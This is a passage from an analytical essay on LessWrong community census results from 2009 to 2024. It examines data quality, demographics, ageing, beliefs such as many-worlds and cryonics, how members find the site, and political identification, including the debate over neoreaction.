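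Confused answers cause more trouble than joke answers. The census asks for probabilities as percentages from 0 to 100, but some people enter them as decimals. In 2011 Alexander couldn't tell whether an answer of .01 meant 1% or a hundredth of 1%. His spreadsheet also rounded everything to two decimal places, and he eventually stopped trying to prevent it.

The 2024 census included a check question, which asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads. It told people to give the obvious answer so that Screwtape could discard anyone who broke the rules. Of 261 people, 255 answered 50 and four answered 0.5. The other two gave figures just below 50, perhaps to allow for the coin landing on its edge. The question is useful for catching format errors, since an analyst can multiply the other probability answers from the four people who wrote 0.5 by 100. It is less useful for catching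 inattention, because it is so obviously a test that only people who are hardly reading at all would fail it.

Some mistakes are easy to spot. In 2011, one person gave an age of 1, and another claimed to spend 40,579 minutes a day on LessWrong, which is about 28 days. In 2023, someone answered 2,019 when asked how many years they had been in the community. Screwtape changed this to four, assuming the person had entered the year they joined. A misreading that produces a plausible number is much harder to catch. Misreadings of the catastrophe question are an example, because its label and description called for opposite answers for a long time.

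The census has a question near the end about whether people have answered honestly and accurately. Everyone who replied said yes (179 people in 2022, 509 in 2023 and 258 in 2024). Unless they skipped the question, that includes the two people in 2023 who said they were sure that Obama was a hippopotamus. Honest people and liars would both say yes, so the replies can't be used to tell them apart, and Screwtape treats the result as a running joke.

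### Skipped questions

People skipped questions in the 2012 survey for at least three reasons: they had run out of patience, they didn't want to answer, or the question didn't apply to them. Only 0.5% of respondents skipped the question about their sex, near the beginning, while about 20% skipped the philosophical puzzles later on. Fatigue can't fully explain the gaps in the money questions, though, because 950 of the 1,195 respondents said how much they had given to charity but only 644 gave their income.

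The recent censuses follow the same pattern. In one section of the 2024 form, 241 people named their primary language and 193 gave their height, but only 153 gave their income. The honesty question came later and 258 people answered it, so most of those who skipped the income question had not quit the survey.

The published median income of $65,000 describes only the 55% of respondents who reported their income, and nobody knows whether the rest earn more or less.

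Some people may also leave a question blank when their answer is zero. In 2011, 165 people entered a karma score of zero and 406 skipped the question. Alexander assumed that many of the 406 also had no karma, or no account, and called the resulting averages pretty meaningless. In 2024, Screwtape told people without an account to enter zero, which removed much of the ambiguity.

Skipped questions shrink the sample when an analysis needs several answers from the same person. For one test of forecasting skill, Screwtape used only the people who had answered every relevant question in 2023, which left him with 80 of 558 people.

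Shortening the form has helped only modestly. Screwtape asks people to rate the length from 1 (happy to answer more) to 5 (way too long). After he cut about a third of the questions, the share answering 4 or 5 fell from 43% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. But the share of all respondents who answered the honesty question rose only from 91% to 92%, and the share who gave their income rose from 50% to 55%. The ratings also leave out anyone who gave up in frustration before reaching that question.

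### Mistakes by the organisers

Organisers also make errors. *2022 Survey Results* reports in one place that 40 people had voted and 123 had not, and in another that 123 had voted and 40 had not. The second version, which puts turnout at about 75%, is probably right, since 78% of respondents in 2024 said that they had voted in their country's last major election.

The 2017 census, which namespace's "HOWTO" post is about, failed more completely, and even its number of respondents is known only roughly.

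Data have also gone missing over the years as one volunteer replaced another. When Screwtape wanted to compare all ten surveys up to 2023, he could get the files for only about half of them. The 2016 file, from the largest census, labels its twelve probability questions only by number. He assumed that they came in the same order as in earlier years, so any chart of those beliefs over time depends on that guess.

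## Who are the respondents, and how have they changed since 2009?

About nine in ten respondents to the 2024 census were male at birth, nearly eight in ten were white and not Hispanic, seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and half lived in the United States. Most of this was also true of earlier censuses, but the median age rose from 25 in 2009 to 31 in 2024.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2014 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
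|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 28 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Median age | 25 | 25 | 26 | – | 28 | 29 | 31 |
| Male at birth* | 96% | 89% | 87% | – | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Female at birth* | 3% | 8% | 12% | – | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Cisgender men | – | – | 83% | – | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Cisgender women | – | – | 10% | – | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Transgender women | – | – | 2% | – | 3% | 6% | 5% |
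| Transgender men, non-binary and other* | – | – | 5% | – | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| White, non-Hispanic* | 94% | 87% | 86% | – | 83% | 79% | 78% |
| Lives in the United States | – | – | 55% | – | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Highest degree: bachelor's* | – | 37% | 37% | – | 41% | 35% | 39% |
| Highest degree: master's* | – | 16% | 18% | – | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Highest degree: doctorate or professional* | – | 8% | 10% | – | 12% | 12% | 12% |

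An asterisk marks a question whose options changed. Alexander asked a single question about sex or gender in 2009 and 2011, while later censuses asked about the two separately. The results have listed non-binary people separately only since 2023. "Hispanic" was a separate category until 2022, then became "White (Hispanic)". The 2011 form had no option for people whose highest qualification was from high school, so 38% of respondents said they had no degree. After Alexander added the option, that figure fell to 5% in 2014. The percentages for 2011 and 2014 are shares of everyone who took the census, so they are up to about one percentage point lower than shares of those who answered the question.

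Only five of the 166 respondents in 2009 were women. In the comments on Alexander's *Survey Results* (2009), one woman wrote that she had known she was in a minority, but not such a tiny one. The female share had almost tripled by 2011 and reached 12% in 2014, but it hasn't grown since. It fell to 8% in 2024, though this may be chance because the figure rests on 23 people.

When counted by gender instead of sex at birth, women made up 11.7% of those who answered in 2014 and 11.7% in 2024. The share of these women who were transgender rose from about one in seven to 14 of 32.

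Differences in who responds are unlikely to explain the shortage of women. If LessWrong's users were evenly split by sex, men would have to be eleven times as likely as women to answer the census to produce these results. Screwtape's impression is also that 80% to 90% of people at in-person meetups are men.

The respondents have become slightly less white and less American. After the United States, the largest groups in 2024 were from the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and France, with 12 to 19 respondents each. In *2014 Survey Results* (2015), Alexander calculated that, relative to population, New Zealand was ahead of Finland, Australia and then the United States. New Zealand had one respondent for every 224,000 people, the United States one for every 358,000 and India one for every 74 million. Black respondents have been rare throughout, with four in 2011, twelve in 2014 and four in 2024.

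### Is the community growing older?

The mean age hardly changed in the early years. Alexander joked in 2011 that the average user had aged about one week since the spring of 2009. One commenter on the 2009 results worried that such a young forum might reason badly and wanted an average closer to 30, a figure the census reached in 2022.

A group's average age depends on who joins and leaves as well as on members getting older. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape compared LessWrong with a university campus, where the average age stays the same because new students replace the ones who graduate. He suggested that the average age of Britney Spears fans probably rises every year, because the same people remain fans.

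Suppose that a share r of the members each year are newcomers with an average age of N, and that everyone else is a year older than the year before. If people leave at the same rate at every age, an average age of A will stay constant when

(1 − r)(A + 1) + rN = A, which gives A = N + (1 − r)/r.

If newcomers are 24 on average, the group's average age settles at 27 when a quarter of its members are new each year, and at 33 when a tenth are. If nobody joins, the average rises by a year every year.

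LessWrong's survey respondents have become older since 2014, but by less than if the same people had kept answering and no one new had joined. In 2014, a quarter of respondents were 22 or younger, half were 26 or younger and three quarters were 31 or younger. If the group had stayed the same, those three ages would have been 32, 36 and 41 in 2024. They were actually 25, 31 and 37, so the median rose by five years rather than ten. Young people are still finding the site. In 2023, 47 of the 552 people who gave their age were under 20.

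The census also asks how long people have been in the community. Subtracting the mean answer from the mean age gives a rough average age at joining:

| Census | Mean age | Mean years in the community | Implied mean age at joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 26.0 |
| 2014 | 27.7 | about 3.4 | about 24.3 |
| 2022 | 30.1 | 6.1 | 24.0 |
| 2023 | 30.5 | 6.0 | 24.5 |
| 2024 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 25.4 |

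The 2014 figure is approximate because people gave the year they joined. The subtraction is also slightly off in every year because some people answered only one of the two questions.

Even so, it is fairly clear that respondents got older mainly because they had been in the community longer. Between 2014 and 2024 their mean age rose by 4.3 years and their mean time in the community by about 3.2, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the ageing. The mean age at joining rose by only about a year. Some of this ageing was bound to happen as the community got older, because in 2014 neither LessWrong nor Overcoming Bias was ten years old, so nobody could have been a member for that long.

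Before 2014, the typical age of respondents changed little. Respondents had been in the community longer than those in 2009, but the people joining were younger than the founding group.

The mean age will probably rise a little further. In 2024 about a tenth of respondents had been in the community for a year or less. With newcomers aged 24 or 25, the formula gives an eventual average of 33 or 34. That may be too high, because newcomers are less likely to hear about the census, which would make their true share larger than a tenth.

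Screwtape has tried to follow age groups from one census to the next. When he plotted the ages in the files he had, he saw unusually many people aged 21 and 23 in 2011 and aged 22 and 24 in 2012, as if the same people had come back a year older. He spent hours trying to devise a proper statistical test for this, without success. He did see that the age distribution had no trend between 2011 and 2016 and then moved upwards at some point before 2022. He was suspicious of that shift because both of the later surveys he was looking at were his own.

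He also looked for groups who had joined at the same time. In 2012 there was a spike in people who had been in the community for five years. It should have reappeared at 15 years in the 2022 census, but the spike there was at 16, and he wondered whether he had made an error or the two spikes were unrelated.

Another possible explanation is the timing of the censuses. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, so its first readers had been around for just under six years when they took the 2012 census that November. By February 2023, when most people took the "2022" census, they had been around for just over sixteen. If Screwtape's charts count only completed years, those readers would appear at five years in the first census and sixteen in the second.

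### Relationships, religion and ethics

As respondents have aged, the share who are students has fallen from 43% in 2011 to 19% in 2024, and the share who are married has risen from 18% in 2014 to 27% in 2024. However, 83% of respondents still have no children.

The share of respondents who prefer polyamory, meaning several relationships at once with everyone's consent, rose from 13% in 2011 to 15% in 2014 and 20% in 2024. Most prefer monogamy (55% in 2024), and a quarter have no preference or aren't sure. Only 5.6% of those who answered in 2024 had more than one partner, about the same as the 5.3% in 2014. The share calling themselves heterosexual fell from 83% in 2011 to 70% in 2024, while the bisexual share rose from 11% to 18%.

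Most respondents are atheists, and most grew up in religious families. In 2024, 64% described themselves as atheist and not spiritual, 13% as atheist but spiritual, 11% as agnostic and 9% as theist, either lukewarm or committed. In the same survey, 63% said their families had been theist while they were growing up, barely changed from about 60% in 2011.

Respondents have become slightly less uniform in their religious views. The share who are atheist and not spiritual fell from 82% in 2009 to 73% in 2011, 70% in 2014 and 64% in 2024. The share who are theists rose from under 4% in 2011 to 7% in 2014 and 9% in 2024, although the 2024 figure represents only 25 people.

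On ethics there is almost no movement at all. In 2024, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Another 15% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 8% favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rules. The consequentialist share has been between 60% and 64% in every census in the table from 2011 onwards that reports it. It was higher in 2009, at 73%, but only 128 people answered and virtue ethics wasn't on the form. (Five people wrote it in and complained.)

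The 2022 results list 48 believers in natural law as 3.2% of the total, but this line is almost certainly left over from the 2014 post and shouldn't be used to compare the years. Both numbers are identical to those for 2014, and the other 2022 answers already account for everyone.

### Many-worlds, simulations and frozen bodies

Since 2009 the census has asked for the probability of a set of claims that the community likes to argue about. These are the median answers, in per cent:

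| Claim | 2009 | 2011 | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The many-worlds interpretation is true | 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| There is other intelligent life in the observable universe | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| There is other intelligent life in our galaxy | 35 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| We are living in a simulation | 5 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| An average person cryonically frozen today will be revived | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
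| Someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Humans are causing significant global warming | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| God exists | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Something supernatural exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky argued for it at length in the Sequences, and people have sometimes treated belief in it as a test of membership in the rationalist community. The survey answers don't support that, because respondents have disagreed about many-worlds for a decade. In 2024 the median probability they gave it was 50%, with a quarter of respondents at 20% or lower and another quarter at 75% or higher.

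Some evidence suggests that the founding texts influence readers' beliefs. In 2009, respondents who had read more of Yudkowsky's and Robin Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias gave higher probabilities to many-worlds and cryonics, which the blog had covered in depth, but not to God or aliens. The posts may have persuaded people, or people who already agreed may have kept reading. From 2011 to 2014, the share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rose from 23% to 28%, but the median probability for many-worlds fell by 15 points, so something else outweighed any effect the texts had on that belief.

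In 2014 Alexander noticed that the same people tended to accept many-worlds, cryonics, the simulation hypothesis and atheism, and he called this an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor. The correlations behind it are mostly weak. Many-worlds and cryonics correlated at 0.20, so answers to one question account for about 4% of the variation in answers to the other. The exceptions are pairs that are close in subject, such as cryonics and living to 1,000, which correlated at 0.48.

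Belief in global warming has changed the most steadily. Screwtape found that the group most confident in it had grown from census to census while the sceptics disappeared. His data can't show whether the sceptics changed their minds or stopped taking the survey.

The median respondent still doesn't believe in God, though the median probability has risen from zero to 1%. The 75th percentile rose more, from 3% in 2014 to 20% in 2024. The question defines God as a supernatural creator, so God should be no more likely than the supernatural in general, but in recent surveys the median for God is higher. Commenters noticed the same inconsistency in the 2009 averages. One suggested that some people believe in a natural creator, such as whoever might be running a simulation, and ignore the word "supernatural".

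#### Who signs up for cryonics

In 2009, three respondents (about 2%) had signed up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. The share was 4% in 2011 and 2014, 3% in 2022 and 5% (13 people) in 2024. Another 25% in 2024 said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it or couldn't where they lived, and 30% didn't want to.

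*LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis on Gwern.net, begins with a puzzle that Alexander found in the 2012 census. A sixth of the forum's veterans had signed up for cryonics and none of the newcomers had, but the veterans thought it less likely to work. The 2011 answers had shown a similar pattern. One user suggested several reasons, including luck, greater age and income, less procrastination, and more willingness to act on a small chance of a large benefit.

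The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reported that, as one might expect, people who had signed up for cryonics or were considering it gave higher probabilities than the rest. The foundation saw this as contradicting the earlier finding.

Both can be true, because one compares veterans with newcomers and the other compares people by what they have decided. Suppose the sixth of veterans who have signed up give cryonics a 20% chance of working, the other veterans 10%, and the newcomers 15%. The veterans' average is then below 12%, lower than the newcomers', even though the people who signed up are the most hopeful. Belief also explains only part of the decision. In an analysis of the 2023 census listed in LessWrong's index of survey posts, Andy McKenzie found only a weak link between people's estimates and their interest in cryonics.

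Men and women have differed on some of these questions. In 2011, men gave an average probability of 25% that someone alive at the time would live to the age of 1,000, compared with 9% for women.

### How people find LessWrong

In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction in which Harry learns the scientific method before he arrives at Hogwarts. He finished it in 2015, and it is still one of the main ways people discover the forum.

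| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 18% | 26% | 29% | 28% | 22% |
| Link on Alexander's blog | in the row below | in the row below | 9% | 16% | 17% |
| Link on another blog or site | 24% | 31% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| There since Overcoming Bias | 28% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| A friend | 11% | 13% | 14% | 11% | 13% |
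| A search engine | 9% | 8% | 16% | 7% | 8% |

Whether the story ranks as the largest source depends on how the form groups the others, though Screwtape says it is basically always the largest. In 2011 and 2014, when all links were a single category, more people had come through links than through the story. No individual site came close to the story. Alexander's blog was the most common one in 2014, and only 40 people named it. The recent censuses list his blog separately from other links, which puts the story first. Combining the two link categories would have put links ahead again in 2024, by 28% to 22%.

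Screwtape found that in the 2023 survey, the story also led among people who had joined after Yudkowsky finished writing it. Among respondents who had been in the community for five years or less, 22% had come through the story and 19% through Alexander's blog. In 2024 he looked at people with a year or less in the community, and the blog led by nine people to eight.

A difference of one person means nothing, and the people counted as newcomers may not all be new. Screwtape's breakdown has 42 newcomers, but only 26 respondents said they had been in the community for a year or less. The other 16 may have left that question blank. The data support only the conclusion that both sources still bring people in.

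Other fiction by rationalist authors has never had the same effect, and accounts for about 1% of arrivals. Screwtape attributes the difference to the huge popularity of Yudkowsky's story among Harry Potter fans who would never have read an economics professor's blog. Publishing it under the pen name "Less Wrong" may also have helped. Screwtape thinks the story has probably reached most of the readers it can, and that something different, such as a musical or a video game, might be needed to find a new audience.

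### How they compare with ACX readers and the American public

The General Social Survey is a long-running survey of American adults that uses random sampling. In November 2025 Screwtape compared its 2024 results with the ACX survey of 2025 in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*. Adding the 2024 census shows where the forum and the blog differ:

| | LessWrong census, 2024 | ACX survey, 2025 | General Social Survey, 2024 |
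|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 32.0 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Male | 92% | 88% | 45% |
| White | 78% | 87% | 70% |
| Married | 27% | 44% | 41% |
| Student | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 70% | 88% | 36% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 31% | 51% | 14% |
| Theist of some kind | 11% | about 20% | about 73% |
| Jewish family background | 9% | 11% | 1% |

Screwtape used the ACX survey because it is much larger, and treated it as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. The approximation is close enough on sex, but not on age, education or religion. ACX readers are more than five years older than the forum's users and more likely to have a degree, partly because fewer of them are still studying. They are also nearly twice as likely to be theists.

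He also warned that an AI model had written much of his analysis and that he was new to working this way. The median age he found for Astral Codex Ten readers was exactly 40 because the public file rounds ages to the nearest ten. The true median could be anywhere from about 35 to 44. Rounding affects the mean much less.

He was surprised that 55% of the American sample were women. Women make up about 51% of American adults, so he probably used the unweighted answers. That would also inflate the share of Black respondents, which he gives as 18%, compared with 0.6% among ACX readers. Reweighting wouldn't close a gap that large. The figures for white respondents are harder to compare, because the American question doesn't exclude Hispanic people and the other two do. Many ACX readers also live outside the United States, so differences between countries may explain part of any gap.

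The marriage figures puzzled him more. About a third of both groups were single and slightly over two fifths were married, even though 27% of the Americans were divorced, separated or widowed and the ACX survey doesn't offer those answers. "Single" means different things in the two surveys. The American one includes everybody who has never married, even people who live with a partner, while the ACX survey lets those people say that they are in a relationship, as 24% of readers did. The similar figures for single people are therefore a coincidence. The married shares are easier to compare, and slightly more of the readers are married despite being twelve years younger on average.

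The differences in education are too large for these problems to explain. ACX readers are more than three times as likely as the American respondents to have a graduate or professional degree. They are also much less religious, with 77% describing themselves as atheist or agnostic, while 73% of Americans report a faith. The religious backgrounds of their families differ far less. About two thirds of readers come from Protestant or Catholic families, compared with about four fifths of Americans, so most of the gap in belief must come from people who left their family's religion.

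ACX readers also seemed less worried about AI than the public in Screwtape's comparison, but he soon found that this was because the two surveys had asked about different risks. Among readers, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly final, while 68% of Americans were that worried about AI taking over many people's jobs.

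## What are their politics?

Most respondents to the LessWrong census place themselves on the left, a large minority are libertarians, and very few are conservatives. In 2024 Screwtape listed political labels and asked, "with which of these labels do you MOST identify?" Of the 258 people who answered, 36% chose liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative and 1% reactionary.

| Label chosen (%) | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
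|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 38 | 36 | 37 | 36 | 29 | 27 | 32 | 36 |
| Libertarian | 45 | 33 | 31 | 27 | 26 | 34 | 25 | 28 |
| Socialist | 12 | 28 | 28 | 31 | – | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Social democrat | – | – | – | – | 40 | 16 | 22 | 18 |
| Conservative | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Reactionary | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All left-wing labels | 51 | 64 | 66 | 69 | 69 | 52 | 67 | 64 |
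| People who chose a label | 138 | 1,053 | 1,155 | 1,594 | 1,456 | 165 | 493 | 258 |

The row for all left-wing labels combines liberals, social democrats, socialists, communists, greens and syndicalists. It leaves out anarchists, who can be left-wing or right-wing. The figures for 2011 to 2014 are slightly higher than the published ones because Alexander's percentages included people who skipped the question.

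### How the menu shapes the answer

Libertarians were the largest group in 2009, with 62 of the 138 usable answers in Alexander's *Survey Results*. Libertarians and conservatives together numbered 68, against 70 liberals and socialists. By 2011 liberals and socialists were ahead by 671 to 382. The number of libertarians had risen to 352, but the number of socialists had grown faster, from 17 to 290.

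A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* analysed the answers of 822 respondents and found that people who had been in the community longer were more likely to be libertarian and less likely to be socialist. Neither karma nor the amount of the Sequences they had read was significantly linked to their politics, which counts against the idea that the forum's founding texts turn people into libertarians. To explain the difference between older and newer members, the commenter guessed that many early users had come from Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog, and that later arrivals included more people from outside the United States.

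The wording may have affected people's answers too. One user, a libertarian socialist, chose "socialism" in 2011 because the examples on the form showed that "libertarian" meant the American, pro-market kind. Without the examples, this user would have chosen "libertarian".

Alexander was reluctant to change the question because he wanted to see whether the forum had moved left or right since the previous survey. In 2014 he did rename one option from "socialist" to "social democratic", but kept its description. The share choosing that option rose from 31% to 40% and the share of liberals fell from 36% to 29%, while the left as a whole stayed at 69%. In *2014 Survey Results* he concluded that many liberals had switched because they found the new name easier to accept.

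The number of people who choose "libertarian" depends just as much on the other options. In 2014, 379 respondents chose it from Alexander's short list. On a longer list that he also gave them, 164 chose "libertarian" and 192 chose "left-libertarian", a label for people who combine a strong belief in personal freedom with some left-wing aims. So more than half of the people who picked one of the two libertarian labels on the longer list chose the left-wing one.

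In his 2022 survey, Screwtape mistakenly let people write in their own answer under "Other". Libertarians came first with 56 people, ahead of 45 liberals, but he suspected that the write-ins had drawn people away from the more popular labels. In 2023 he moved the write-ins to a separate question and liberals came first, which he took as confirmation.

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Only ten people chose "Other" in 2022, so even if all ten had been liberals, the libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55. Their lead depended more on the left being split among 45 liberals, 27 social democrats and 11 socialists. The libertarian share was also unusually high that year, but the sample was small and Screwtape had advertised the census only on LessWrong.

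None of the standard lists of political labels has had an option for centrists or for people who reject labels. When Screwtape gave people a separate space to describe their politics in 2023, the most common answers were "centrist" (17 people) and "none" (16). People in the centre have to skip the standard question or choose a side, so we can't tell from the results how many of the liberals and libertarians are moderates.

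In the United States, "liberal" usually means left of centre, while in much of Europe it often suggests support for free markets. In a more detailed poll after the 2011 census, 31% chose the most popular of twelve options, which combined left-libertarians with moderate liberals from outside the United States, and 28% chose the option for American liberals, progressives and social democrats. About half of recent census respondents live outside the United States, so a change in where respondents come from could change the share who call themselves liberal, even if nobody's views changed.

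The apparent rise in conservatives mostly reflects small numbers. Their share rose from 2% in 2023 to 5% in 2024, but their number rose only from 10 to 13, while the number of respondents fell by almost half. With random samples of these sizes, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in forty comparisons. The 2024 survey offered eleven political labels, so one jump this large is not very surprising. The conservative share was also 5% in 2014.

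### What they think about particular issues

Questions about specific issues avoid some of the trouble with labels. Respondents to several censuses have rated their views on a scale from 1 to 5. About 1,300 people answered each of these questions in 2013 and 2014, and about 160 did in 2022. The table gives the mean, with the median in brackets:

| Issue, and what a 5 means | 2013 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
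| Abortion: pro-choice | 4.4 (5) | 4.4 (5) | 4.2 (5) |
| Immigration: more open | 4.1 (4) | 4.0 (4) | 4.1 (5) |
| Basic income: strongly in favour | 3.8 (4) | 3.9 (4) | 3.7 (4) |
| Feminism: very favourable | 3.8 (4) | 3.7 (4) | 3.4 (4) |
| Minimum wage: should be higher | 3.2 (3) | 3.2 (3) | 2.8 (3) |
| Taxes: should be higher | 3.1 (3) | 3.1 (3) | 2.7 (3) |

Respondents agree most on abortion and immigration, where left-wingers and libertarians often want the same thing. Basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, also has supporters in both camps. The two camps disagree on taxes and the minimum wage, and the average answer on those questions is close to the middle of the scale. These answers fit the respondents' political labels, which are about two thirds left-wing and a quarter to a third libertarian.

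The average scores for taxes and the minimum wage were lower in 2022 than in 2014. The 2022 sample had a larger share of libertarians, which could explain the drop, so it isn't good evidence that anyone changed their mind.

In 2012 Alexander also asked people to take the Political Compass, an online test that scores their answers to a series of statements on two scales, each running from −10 to 10. On the economic scale, where negative numbers are left-wing, the median of the 476 scores in *2012 Survey Results* was −3.4, and three quarters were at −0.3 or lower. On the other scale, where negative numbers mean opposition to authority, the median was −5.2 and three quarters were at −4 or lower. Most of these respondents were therefore libertarian in the broad sense of wanting the state to leave people alone, but on the economic left.

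Party registration gives a similar picture for Americans. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 226 to 58 in 2013, 221 to 55 in 2014 and 358 to 72 in 2016. The 2022 figures are less certain because *2022 Survey Results* has two tables that both list 36 Democrats but give different numbers of Republicans (two and seven). Few self-described libertarians belong to the Libertarian Party. In 2014, 379 people of all nationalities called themselves libertarian, but only 26 Americans were registered with the party.

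Religion probably explains part of the shortage of conservatives. One LessWrong user argued that a conservative without religious opinions is likely to end up as a libertarian. The 2013 results give this some support. People who gave a higher probability to God's existence tended to be less pro-choice (a correlation of −0.46), but belief in God was only weakly related to views on taxes (about −0.14). A group with few believers will therefore have few opponents of abortion, but its economic views can still vary widely.

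Respondents' opinions on different political issues are correlated much as they are elsewhere, even though LessWrong discourages political argument and rationalists often say that party loyalty ruins clear thinking. In 2014, people who favoured higher taxes also tended to favour a higher minimum wage (a correlation of 0.59) and feminism (0.41). They also tended to think it more likely that humans are causing global warming (0.39), although that is a question of fact. After seeing similar correlations in 2013, Alexander told users that they were doing terribly at avoiding partisan politics.

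### Readers of Alexander's blog

Alexander has asked his blog's readers many of the same questions. In his earlier *SSC Survey*, they chose from a list of political labels that he had matched to the LessWrong census, then placed themselves on a "classic political spectrum" from far left to far right. He also asked separately whether they identified as feminists or members of the social justice community, and whether they identified as neoreactionaries, members of a movement hostile to democracy. Because he asked separately, a conservative who was also a neoreactionary could report both.

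Donald Trump is very unpopular with Astral Codex Ten readers, though slightly less so than he was. In the 2025 survey, taken just weeks after he won about half of the popular vote, 7.4% of respondents rated him favourably (4 or 5 on a five-point scale), up from 4.3% a year earlier. Alexander attributed the rise to Trump's election victory and political rehabilitation. With nearly 6,000 respondents in each survey, the rise is too large to be random variation, but a change in who answered might explain it.

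Readers were also much more lenient on crime than Alexander had expected from the comments on his posts. Eighty-six percent wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for someone caught for the tenth time. At the other extreme, 1.3% chose the death penalty, few enough that many of them may have been joking.

Most readers wanted the police to leave homeless encampments alone except to arrest people who harassed others. Some of these readers also wanted the police to place anyone who seemed mentally ill in an institution. Alexander agreed with them but doubted that the courts could reliably tell which residents were harassers or mentally ill. He suggested that readers and commenters might agree on the best policy and differ only on what to do if it proved impossible. If so, the comments could be much harsher than the survey answers even if the two groups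 had similar values.

### Libertarian, compared with whom?

Effective altruists are the closest comparison group, since many of them also use LessWrong. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of the movement, which had 2,078 respondents in all, 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The share on the left is a little higher than LessWrong's 64%, but the libertarian share is about a quarter of LessWrong's.

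Part of that difference arises because the effective altruism survey let people choose the centre and LessWrong's didn't. This can't explain all of it, because even if every centrist in the effective altruism survey had chosen "libertarian" instead, libertarians would have made up 19% of the total, compared with 28% on LessWrong.

Right-leaning respondents may also have been more likely to drop out of the effective altruism survey. Among the 2022 respondents whose answers the organisers could track, 85% of those on the centre-right and 83% of those on the right didn't reappear in 2024, compared with about three quarters of those in the centre and on the left. But the centre-right and right groups had only 61 and 18 people, and some of the missing may have answered again without identifying themselves.

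It is fair to call LessWrong libertarian in the sense that libertarians are far more common there than in a neighbouring community, but no census, not even the one in 2009, has found that most users are libertarians.

The left clearly outnumbered the right in the forum's 2024 sample, however libertarians are classified. The sample had 164 people on the left. It had 88 on the right if all libertarians count as right-wing, and 17 if none do. The count of 88 is probably too high, because many libertarians called themselves left-libertarians in 2014.

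Critics have also attacked the forum from the other direction. One user argued that neoliberals, who favour free markets and global trade, dominated LessWrong, and another replied that the survey results didn't support this. The census can't settle this, because it has never offered "neoliberal" as an option and many neoliberals could have chosen "liberal" instead.

### The argument about neoreaction

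The most serious accusation is that the community is close to neoreaction. Neoreaction's best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and wanted to replace democracy with something like a monarchy or a company run by a chief executive.

In November 2013 the journalist Klint Finley wrote in TechCrunch that readers might have come across neoreactionaries on LessWrong. Yudkowsky objected to the association and said the forum was explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment. In February 2021 Cade Metz wrote in The New York Times that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries but had also given them a platform on his blog.

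People who reject the connection can point to how few respondents choose the label:

| Census | Reactionaries | Conservatives on the same list |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 30 | 24 |
| 2013 | 40 | 16 |
| 2014 | 29 | 23 |
| 2022 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | 6 | 10 |
| 2024 | 3 | 13 |

Reactionaries have never been more than about 3% of respondents, and in 2024 they were 1%. The figures for 2012 to 2014 come from Alexander's alternative lists, because his standard list had no reactionary option. The label was "neoreactionary" in 2014 and "reactionary" in the other years. In 2012, 19 people also described themselves as "Moldbuggian" in a third version of the question.

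But the early figures also help to explain where the critics got their impression, because most of the few conservatives on LessWrong in 2013 were neoreactionaries. In a 2014 essay, Alexander used the census to show how rare conservatives were on the forum. About 4% of users had chosen the label, he wrote, but 3% were neoreactionaries, whom he called a bizarre local sect, and only 1% were ordinary conservatives.

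The critics and their opponents are also often talking about different percentages. The census can estimate what share of LessWrong users are neoreactionaries, but not what share of neoreactionaries use LessWrong. Suppose that 2% of the forum's users in 2013 were neoreactionaries and, to invent two numbers, that the forum had 20,000 users and the whole movement had 2,000 followers. Then one neoreactionary in five would have been a LessWrong user. The forum could therefore have mattered a great deal to neoreaction even if neoreactionaries were rare on it.

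A small group can also be very visible if its members comment often. If 2.4% of users each wrote ten times as many comments as each other user, they would write about a fifth of all comments. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Alexander's readers and commenters differed on crime, but nobody has counted how many comments neoreactionaries wrote on either site.

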